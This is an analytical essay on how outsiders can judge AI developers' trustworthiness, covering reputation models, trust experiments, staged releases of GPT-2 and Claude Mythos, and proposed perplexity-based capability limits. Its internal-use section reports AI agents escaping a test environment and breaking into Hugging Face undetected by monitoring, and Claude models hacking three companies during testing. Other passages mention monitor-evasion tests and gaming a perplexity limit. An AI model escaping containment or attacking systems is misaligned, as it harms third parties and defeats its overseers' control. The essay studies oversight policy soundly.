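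A sacrifice is good evidence that a company cares about safety only if it is larger than an impostor could hope to recover, yet still acceptable to a company that values safety for its own sake. A company that expects to earn $5 billion from a reputation for caution will spend $1 billion to acquire it, whatever its character. A sacrifice of a given size therefore becomes weaker evidence as trust becomes more valuable. Outsiders also have to rule out other motives for the sacrifice, since even an opportunist would delay a launch if the product was not ready.

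### What a reputation is worth

The reputation incentive is the reason to behave well now that comes from wanting to be relied on later. Its strength is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let v be what being trusted is worth to the developer in each period, and let d be its discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar that arrives a period later. A developer that keeps faith forever receives

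v + dv + d²v + … = v/(1 − d)

If it betrays trust, it receives v and an extra gain g in the current period, and then nothing, because nobody trusts it again. Keeping faith pays as long as v/(1 − d) is at least v + g, or

g ≤ v × d/(1 − d)

With d at 0.9, the right-hand side is 9v, so the developer will resist any temptation worth up to nine periods of being trusted. With d at 0.5 the limit is one period, and at 0.99 it is 99.

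Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use this condition to sort agents into types. In their model, a principal decides how much to entrust to an agent, who either cooperates or betrays the principal and ends the relationship. An agent is a "good" type if his temptation is within the limit and a "bad" type, who will eventually betray, if it is above the limit. The good agent need not have better motives, only a weaker temptation. Under Annette Baier's distinction between reliance and trust, the principal can rely on such an agent, but it is doubtful that she can trust him.

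The formula holds only if outsiders discover every betrayal immediately and withdraw all their trust. If they discover only one in ten, the expected penalty shrinks to a tenth, and with d at 0.9 the limit falls from 9 periods' value to 0.9. If an exposed developer would also keep half its business, the limit falls to 0.45. A developer therefore has a much stronger incentive to behave well in ways customers can see, such as keeping a service running, than in how it handles an embarrassing test result internally.

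The size of the prize matters just as much. Suppose that being trusted is worth $2 billion a year to a developer with a discount factor of 0.9. It will break its word only for a gain of more than $18 billion. Over the years, it turns down chances to gain $1 billion, $5 billion and $15 billion by doing so. Then a shortcut on safety offers it a decisive lead in AI, which it values at $100 billion. The developer takes the shortcut, though its character hasn't changed. Observers could not have predicted this from its record, because every earlier temptation was below the $18 billion limit.

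A decisive lead could also weaken the penalty. If customers and governments have no comparable developer to turn to, they may have to go on dealing with the one that betrayed them, and it would keep much of v. A developer that expects the competition to end soon also has less future value to protect. If it thinks there is an even chance each year that other people's trust will stop mattering to it, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the limit drops from nine years' value to about ten months'. The extreme case is a relationship with a known last round. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) point out in *Building trust* that theory predicts people will trust less as that round approaches, even when the other party has a perfect record.

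An incentive that makes companies behave well also makes it harder to learn why they do. As long as the incentive outweighs the temptation to misbehave, an opportunistic company and a principled one act the same way, so their good conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help an outsider tell which kind she is dealing with. She can rely on either while the incentive works, but even after ten years of good conduct she knows no more than at the start about what the company will do when it stops working.

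### Starting small

People who are unsure of a new partner often risk a little first and more later. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship. Each may be a good or a bad type. In the best equilibria (patterns of behaviour that neither partner gains by leaving), the stakes generally start small and grow. Bad types reveal themselves quickly, and two good types can go on to cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

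The reason lies in how fast the stakes grow. A bad type is going to betray at some point, so its only decision is when. Take Hua and Watson's payoffs, with periods of length one. When the stakes are s, the agent earns s by cooperating and s × x by betraying, which ends the relationship. If the stakes next period will be s′, the agent can betray now for sx, or cooperate once more and betray next period, which is worth s + ds′x today. Betraying now is better as long as

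s′/s ≤ (x − 1)/(dx)

For an agent with x = 20 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 1.056. If the stakes grow by less than 5.6 percent per period, this agent betrays immediately, while there is little to lose. If they grow faster, it behaves perfectly and waits. A larger temptation raises this threshold, but never above 1/d, which here means 11 percent growth per period. That limit is lower for a more patient agent, because it is more willing to wait. With d = 0.99, the limit is 1 percent.

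The trusting side also has to stick to its slow schedule. Early successes make it more confident and eager to speed up, and a bad type that foresees this will wait for the larger stakes. Watson contrasts his 2002 model, in which the types separate quickly, with an earlier one in which partners could renegotiate. Hua and Watson also allow such changes of plan, and still find that the relationship starts small, that the stakes rise gradually to their maximum, and that cooperation is possible whatever the mix of types.

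AI developers fit this model badly because the trusting side does not control how fast the stakes grow. The stakes depend largely on what a developer's models can do, and the developer and its competitors decide how quickly that increases. If the stakes double each year, they grow far faster than 11 percent, and an opportunist with a discount factor of 0.9 does better by waiting. We should then expect good conduct with today's models both from a trustworthy company and from one that is waiting to betray trust for a larger gain.

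### Experiments on gradual trust

Starting small works in the laboratory, up to a point. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. In each game, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. If x is at stake, two cooperators get 3x each, two defectors get x each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4x while the cooperator gets nothing. The stakes of the two games added up to ten, and a computer split them at random. Pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first game and the rest in the second.

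Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, then let students choose the split. Each partner proposed a split, and the computer picked one of the two. In sessions of twenty rounds, with a new partner each time, the share of students who preferred to start small rose from 36 percent in the first six rounds to 54 percent in the last six. The best split was again close to one third and two thirds. Over the last ten rounds, pairs earned about 10 percent more than pairs in the earlier experiment, partly because they chose better splits and partly because they cooperated more at a given split. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players learned something about a partner from a sensible proposal.

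Making the first game too small spoiled the effect. Players give up almost nothing by cooperating when the stakes are tiny, so those who intend to defect later will cooperate too, and cooperation in the first game is no longer good evidence of how someone will play later. Starting small can still make people more trusting. Andreoni and Samuelson describe an experiment by Binmore and colleagues in which players were more willing to trust a randomly chosen opponent with large amounts if they had risked small amounts first. Trust that grows this way may exceed what the evidence supports.

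Kartal and colleagues ran a larger test, with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, that compared gradual trust with all-or-nothing trust. In the gradual games, a sender chose no, low, medium or high trust. In the all-or-nothing games, the sender could choose only no trust or high trust. If the sender showed any trust, the receiver either returned it or defaulted. In the baseline, a round without trust gave the sender 24 points and the receiver 15. If the sender chose high trust and the receiver returned it, the sender got 56 and the receiver 42. A receiver who defaulted on high trust got 80, and the sender got nothing.

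Receivers had a discount factor of 0.5, so by the formula above they should resist defaulting if it gained them no more than the value of being trusted for one round. That value was 27 points (42 minus 15), and defaulting brought an extra 38, so a receiver who cared only about money would default. However, one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and everyone knew this, so receivers who wanted to default could imitate it.

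Many students did imitate the computer. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, student receivers returned low trust 59 percent of the time and high trust 24 percent of the time. A return of low trust was therefore about 1.7 times as probable from the computer as from a student, and a return of high trust about 4.2 times as probable. These likelihood ratios were closer together, at 1.5 and 1.9, in a version with smaller gains for senders. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had copied the computer when trust was low because they hoped to get more trust later.

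Kartal and colleagues ran four versions and scored each from 0 (nobody gained from trust) to 1 (full cooperation throughout). The table gives the scores for both players together and for senders alone.

| Version | Both players, gradual | Both players, all or nothing | Senders, gradual | Senders, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.079 | 0.121 |
| Larger losses for senders after a default | 0.266 | 0.314 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
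| Smaller gains for senders from cooperation | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Smaller gains, and three receivers in eight always default | 0.130 | 0.012 | −0.011 | −0.135 |

Gradual trust helped when untrustworthy receivers were common and there was little to gain. Under those conditions, most senders in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust, while senders in the gradual game could test their partners before trusting them fully. In the baseline version, gradual trust did harm, because enough receivers returned high trust for senders to take the risk, and testing delayed the larger gains. The other two versions showed no significant difference. Receivers also tended to return high trust more often in the all-or-nothing games. Kartal and colleagues suggest that well-meaning receivers may have taken constant testing as a sign that nobody expected them to be honest, or that selfish receivers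 may have learned to think more strategically in the gradual game.

Outsiders deciding whether to trust a developer are in the senders' position, so the senders' scores matter most to them. Gradual trust never made senders significantly worse off, and in the last version it spared them most of their losses. In the baseline version it mainly hurt receivers, whose gains included what they took by defaulting. The case for caution may also be stronger outside the experiment. Senders saw every default immediately and lost at most 44 points from it, while someone who trusts a developer with something dangerous could lose far more and find out much later.

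### Why reputations fade

A default was unmistakable in these experiments, but customers of a real firm usually see only results, which depend partly on luck. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, and it greatly affects how long a reputation can last.

In the standard example, a firm chooses whether to work hard or slack off, and a series of customers choose between an expensive product and a basic one. The firm earns 2 per period if it works hard and sells the expensive product, 3 if it slacks and sells the expensive product, and 1 if it slacks and sells the basic one. Customers want the expensive product only if they expect hard work. Mailath and Samuelson explain how a reputation can create that expectation. If customers think there is even a small chance that the firm is a "committed" type that always works hard, a patient, self-interested firm can imitate that type until customers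 expect hard work, and earn close to 2 per period on average.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved that a firm with no commitment to working hard cannot pass as committed forever. Suppose that hard work gives a good result 90 percent of the time and slacking 50 percent of the time. A bad result is then five times as likely from a firm that slacks. If customers think the firm is equally likely to be working hard or slacking, a single bad result cuts their confidence in it from 50 to 17 percent, so the firm has a strong reason to avoid one. But if they are already 99.9 percent confident, the same bad result leaves them 99.5 percent confident. Slacking now does almost no harm to the firm's reputation, so the firm begins to slack occasionally. Customers cannot tell any one lapse from bad luck, but the lapses slowly show up in the overall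 pattern of results, and in the long run customers almost certainly learn that the firm was never committed.

There are two exceptions. When customers can see a firm's conduct directly, a single lapse exposes it, and fear of exposure can keep the firm honest indefinitely. A reputation can also last if it is for something the firm would do anyway. An AI developer can therefore keep a lasting reputation for a reliable product, but neither exception applies to a reputation for restraint in matters that outsiders can barely see.

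The mathematics concerns the very long run, and a patient firm may benefit from its reputation for many years before then. Mailath and Samuelson think the long run still matters, because an observer often does not know how old a relationship is, and because someone who cares about society as a whole must also care about later customers.

The main explanation for how reputations can last is that firms change. A firm may lose a key employee or come under new management without its customers noticing. Customers who always allow for this never become certain of the firm, so each new result still influences them. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's models, a competent firm works hard to show that an incompetent one has not replaced it, provided that hard work costs little enough. Without the possibility of replacement, this incentive disappears once customers are convinced. Ekmekci, Gossner and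 Wilson prove a more general result in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*. If unseen replacements are rare, but not too rare in relation to the firm's patience, the firm can expect nearly the full benefit of a reputation after any history, good or bad.

A firm with a lasting reputation may still cheat its customers from time to time. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Christopher Phelan in which an opportunistic firm builds up its reputation, exploits it by cheating once for profit, and then starts again. The firm is no less likely to cheat after a long record than after a short one. In another model, by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers can see only a fixed number of past periods. The opportunistic firm behaves well until customers can see only good behavior, then cheats immediately. Customers in these models know that an opportunistic firm behaves this way, but they buy anyway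 because the firm might be the type committed to behaving well.

### How well the models fit AI developers

The assumption that types can change fits AI developers. Companies replace their leaders, take on new investors and lose the staff who insisted on caution, and outsiders see only some of this. The possibility of change gives developers a continuing reason to prove themselves, but it also makes old evidence less useful. Suppose an outsider was once certain that a developer was trustworthy, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that the company changes so much that it is only 50 percent likely to be trustworthy afterward. Without new evidence, she should be 95 percent confident after one year and about 80 percent confident after five.

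The formula for the reputation incentive fits customers better than the public. The incentive depends on someone being able to take v away. Customers can do this by leaving, but everyone else must rely on others to do it, such as regulators, courts or customers who care about what happened to them. The developer's self-interest therefore protects non-customers less, although a dangerous model could hurt them just as badly. If the harm were great enough, there might be no later period in which to punish the developer.

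Governments and large business customers also differ from the customers in these models in that they, like the firm, plan for the future. Mailath and Samuelson report that reputation effects are weaker when both sides are long-lived. A long-term partner may hold back even when convinced that the other side will behave well, for fear of how the other side might react later. The result that a patient firm almost always benefits from its reputation applies to firms that face a series of short-term customers.

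A company's concern for its reputation also depends on who makes its decisions. In the models, a firm is one player with one discount factor, but an executive who expects to leave or sell shares within two years may care much less about the company's reputation in ten years. A founder with most of her wealth in the company may care more. Outsiders who rely on the reputation incentive are therefore guessing how far ahead these people look, as well as what the company's profits will be.

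Wanting a good reputation can even make conduct worse. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a model by Ely and Välimäki in which only the expert knows what the customer needs, such as a doctor choosing between aspirin and a heart transplant. If bad doctors recommend too many transplants, a good doctor may avoid recommending a necessary one for fear of looking like them. Patients foresee this and stay away. A developer might likewise avoid running a test, or publishing its result, because a company that reports many problems looks less safe than one that reports none.

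Outsiders' expectations can also undermine the incentive. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) studies the same firm, which can work hard or slack, when its customers expect too much. A firm that always works hard gets good results 90 percent of the time, but customers believe a truly committed firm would get them slightly more often, so no firm can produce the record they are looking for. Vong proves that the extra benefit of a reputation then vanishes, however small the error. With the numbers used above, the most that even a very patient firm can earn falls from about 2 to 1.75, the same as if customers knew from the start that it was self-interested. The incentive survives if some possible conduct would meet the customers' mistaken standard. Even careful developers will have some incidents, so if the public expects a trustworthy developer to have none, all developers could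 have less reason to be careful.

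## Staged release

Outsiders have little control over how fast the stakes of relying on an AI developer grow, but the developer can slow that growth by releasing a model in stages and basing each stage on the results of the last. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) gives the example of a company that lets a small group of internal testers use a model and assesses the results before offering it to more people.

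Several other practices resemble staged release. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable models and learns from the use of each, though each model may go to everyone on the first day. Limited access for vetted users restricts who can use a model, possibly for good. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), for example, announced a model from Anthropic that only organisations on an allow-list could use. Such a list is a stage only if the experience of the organisations on it affects who gets the model next. Companies also introduce ordinary products gradually, to spread the load on their servers or to catch bugs, and expect to reach every customer eventually. A gradual release counts as staged only if someone can name a result that would have stopped it.

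### What a stage needs

As with confidence bootstrapping, starting small makes a release safer only if someone notices failures in time and can act on them. Each stage therefore has to limit exposure, by admitting few users or offering a weaker version of the model, and someone has to monitor how people use it. The developer must also decide beforehand which results would halt the release, and must still be able to halt it if they occur.

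A simple calculation shows why the decision has to come beforehand. Suppose that a stage gives a bad result for 80 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10 percent of safe ones. If the developer always stops after a bad result, safe models go on to the next stage 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 20 percent of the time. Going on then has a likelihood ratio of

0.9/0.2 = 4.5

in favour of the model being safe. Now suppose that the developer has a product to launch and explains away half of the bad results. Safe models go on 95 percent of the time and dangerous ones 60 percent, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. If the developer would go ahead whatever happened, the ratio is 1, and the stage gives outsiders no evidence at all. Someone who sees only that the release went ahead cannot tell these cases apart. A criterion published in advance, together with the results, would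 let her check.

A developer's ability to stop a release depends on how it gives access to the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off one user or everyone. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it, people can copy and modify them, and nobody can recall them. Publishing weights can therefore only be the last step in releasing that model. Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo everything either, since a criminal who has used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw.

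### GPT-2

The best-known staged release involved published weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. The model came in four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1,558-million version in November.

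Anyone could download the smaller versions, so OpenAI was limiting the model's ability and not the number of users. It could not watch what people did with their copies, and relied on public reports and on research partners. In August, OpenAI described work by four of them, who had access to the unreleased full model as well as the 774-million version:

- Cornell University studied how easily disinformation written by the model takes people in.
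- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists could misuse it.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in its output.
- The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise the model's writing after someone had trained it further on a special subject.

Some early results were worrying. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Detection software had an accuracy in the low to mid-90 percent range, and further training of GPT-2 made the software less accurate. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. A detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of human-written articles would wrongly flag 50,000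 out of every million as machine-written, while one that correctly classifies 99.99 percent would wrongly flag 100.

OpenAI also learned that it did not fully control the release. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and any of them could have published a version. By August none had released a full-size model, and some had adopted similar staged approaches. Hugging Face, which made a popular demonstration of GPT-2, decided not to release its large model.

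The release was weaker as a source of evidence because its criterion was unclear. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not say how bad the findings or misuse would have to be. The studies of credibility and detection could fairly count as bad news, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious, but it still released the full model. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI did so because the evidence met its standard or because the planned time had passed.

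### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

Six years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described this episode as a product of mistaken assumptions. It had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive as a sudden jump. If progress is sudden, developers can only practise for the jump, which they do by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of this approach. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the use of the current one.

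Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision, accused the company of rewriting its history. Nolan reports his argument that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with the iterative deployment it now recommends, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden progress. Brundage was more worried about later decisions, because the new account seemed to imply that OpenAI should dismiss concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

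OpenAI evidently changed the wording of its post during the dispute. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version with "disproportionate" instead of the current "outsized", and without the word "initially" in the statement that OpenAI "didn't release the model". Adding "initially" allows for the staged release that Brundage was defending.

In 2019 many researchers called OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nothing terrible followed when the full model came out, but that is weak evidence that the caution was needless. The stages would have passed without serious harm whether GPT-2 was harmless or it was dangerous and the precautions worked, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. Distinguishing them would require other evidence, such as records of misuse that the precautions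 blocked, or the results of releasing a similar model without them.

OpenAI eventually published the full GPT-2 model without restrictions, and the uneventful years that followed suggest that it was much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Having nine months to prepare may have helped people prevent some harm, but it is hard to believe that this was the only reason the release was uneventful.

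This does not make the caution a mistake. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and has a 2 percent chance of preventing 100 units. On average, it prevents twice as much harm as it does. But in 49 cases out of 50 there was no harm to prevent, and the delay will look silly afterwards. Mowshowitz similarly writes that the concerns look foolish only in hindsight, and that the purpose of going step by step was to test the model "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". This slightly overstates OpenAI's control over GPT-2, since it could hold back the next version but could not turn off the ones it had already published.

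How much the episode shows about OpenAI's character depends on why the company held the model back. If half of all untrustworthy developers would have done the same for publicity, its restraint only doubles the odds that it was trustworthy in 2019. The 2025 post is more recent evidence for predicting the company's next decision. If a company treats each release stage that passes without problems as proof that it was too careful, it will become less careful every time its precautions work.

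### Learning from use

Brundage supported releasing models and learning from them. He was the first author of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which is still one of the most concrete arguments for this approach. In June 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 to a small group of users through its own servers. It reviewed what they planned to do, limited how much text they could generate, and tried out riskier uses with a few customers first.

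Deploying GPT-3 taught OpenAI things that would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it went on to stop hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spamming people about dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study of longer answers found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. The standard academic tests also did not reflect the problems it saw in practice.

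In the 2025 post, OpenAI adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt. It acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may someday have to restrict a model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs.

The critics mostly accept that developers learn from how their systems are used, but doubt that they learn enough in time. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, whereas some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from the old. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has mitigated them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting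 on the public". The public bears some of the risk but had no part in the decision.

Some harms are too rare to show up in a small trial. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a release to 100 million people will harm about 1,000 of them. A larger trial is more likely to reveal such harms, but it also exposes more people to them. Other harms develop slowly. If users become dependent on a chatbot over the course of a year, a two-month stage will miss it however many people take part. Trials limited to vetted users can also miss the behavior a developer fears most, because the developer picks people who are unlikely to engage in it.

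A release can also have effects that incident counts leave out. Mowshowitz argues that releasing ChatGPT mainly brought a rush of money and attention into AI and turned OpenAI into a product company. He supports iterative deployment for now, with precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He would also let a developer move faster when it keeps the model on its own servers, because it then has more ways to respond if something goes wrong.

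Competition makes it harder for a developer to hold a release at one stage. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a developer expects its new model to stay ahead of its rivals' for six months, a two-month stage uses up a third of that lead. If it expects them to catch up in three months, the same stage uses up two thirds, and the developer will be tempted to shorten it, even though the model is no safer and rare or slow harms take just as long to appear.

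### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly than OpenAI had restricted GPT-2. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic for the first time published an account of a model's abilities, 244 pages long, without offering the model for sale, and that it announced no plan for a commercial release.

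Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to those with the most software to protect, so that defenders would have a head start before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

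General access came on 9 June with Fable 5, the first of Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed these models to release abilities of this level more widely, with safeguards that block or limit those abilities in risky areas. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), when a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic kept it for vetted partners.

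Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. According to VKTR, it wanted to catch complex attacks and jailbreak attempts that span several requests, and to reduce false alarms. The change made it easier for Anthropic to observe how people used the model. However, some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

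The limited release was clearly valuable as a head start for defenders, but it was less informative as a test of whether the public could safely have such a model. The partners were using Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, so their work could reveal little about how well Fable's blocks on such work would hold up against millions of strangers. The Glasswing page specifies who gets the model and on what terms, but not what results would lead to a wider release or rule one out. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic considered all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months before it released the public version. Anthropic may have built much better safeguards in that time, or it may have grown impatient, and outsiders would need its test results to tell which.

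The restraint was still evidence that Anthropic cared about more than revenue. The company gave up general sales of its best model for about two months, which a developer that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to do. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could rule out other reasons for a small launch, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

US export controls later forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, which showed that a hosted model can be withdrawn. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. The suspension did not result from anything learned during a release stage. Restricted access has since come to look permanent. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, while everyone else uses Fable. Limiting access to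 vetted users may well be the better arrangement for a model whose dangers depend so much on who is using it.

### Use inside the company

By the time a model reaches its first outside user, the developer's staff and automated systems may have been using it for months. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning about this from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Chan said that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing, and that in many cases the companies had not put internal safeguards in place. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, which he did not name.

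The companies' own statements support him. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a major platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that the models had been running without the safety monitoring it applies to public versions.

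There is a good reason to switch off some safeguards during testing, since a tester will learn little about the worst a model can do if it refuses to try. But this justifies disabling refusals much more than disabling monitoring, because a system that watches the model and raises an alarm need not interfere with the test.

Internal use also weakens the evidence from every later stage. Chan suspects that the evaluations companies publish before a release have not reflected how they had actually used the model. A developer's staff could spend months giving a model unmonitored access to the internet, and the developer could then release the same model carefully, with few users at first and a clear criterion for adding more. Outsiders would see only the public release. The three companies that Claude hacked were exposed to the risk without being part of any stage.

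Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a kind of internal stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced models for AI research. The concern is that such models could speed up the creation of their own successors. A waiting period has the advantage of being definite, but it helps only if someone examines the model during that time and can extend the wait.

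### Limits on capability

Staged release as practised so far begins once a model exists. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an earlier checkpoint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

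Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply to all leading developers, so that the careful ones do not fall behind. If they all complied, there would be much less pressure to shorten stages. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but limits that may rise whenever a developer judges its own safeguards adequate would allow almost anything until someone else can check that judgement.

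They also mentioned that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause is more informative than the proposal because it hurt OpenAI's competitive position, whereas publishing the proposal required little sacrifice. But the pause is still limited evidence, because it came after an agent had escaped from a secure environment. Even a company with little concern for safety might stop work at that point, if only to avoid a second escape.

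For the measure, they backed perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures and argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the help this gave competitors. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first phase of its training. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next at position i in a text of N pieces. Then

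loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

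On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

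| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A safety rule could therefore push developers toward a riskier training method.

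Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models of the same perplexity over time. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could slow progress substantially, but at most by roughly half.

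Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is therefore infinite, so it looks useless by this measure. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If the limit then loosened, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump, which would make lessons from the previous model unreliable. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work.

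Developers might have little time between limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. If that pace continues and limits are set a year apart on the old trend, developers would have about seven weeks to demonstrate the safeguards for each one, unless they are willing to stop and wait.

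Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests come closest to the condition Altman and Brockman set for their first threshold, and a model could fail them whatever its perplexity.

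## Incremental autonomy

Under incremental autonomy, a developer lets a model do more without human approval as the model's track record grows. The developer can adjust this separately from staged release, which controls who may use the model. For example, it might sell a coding agent (a model that writes code, edits files and runs commands) to anyone from the first day but require users to approve every command, or give a few vetted users an agent that needs no approval.

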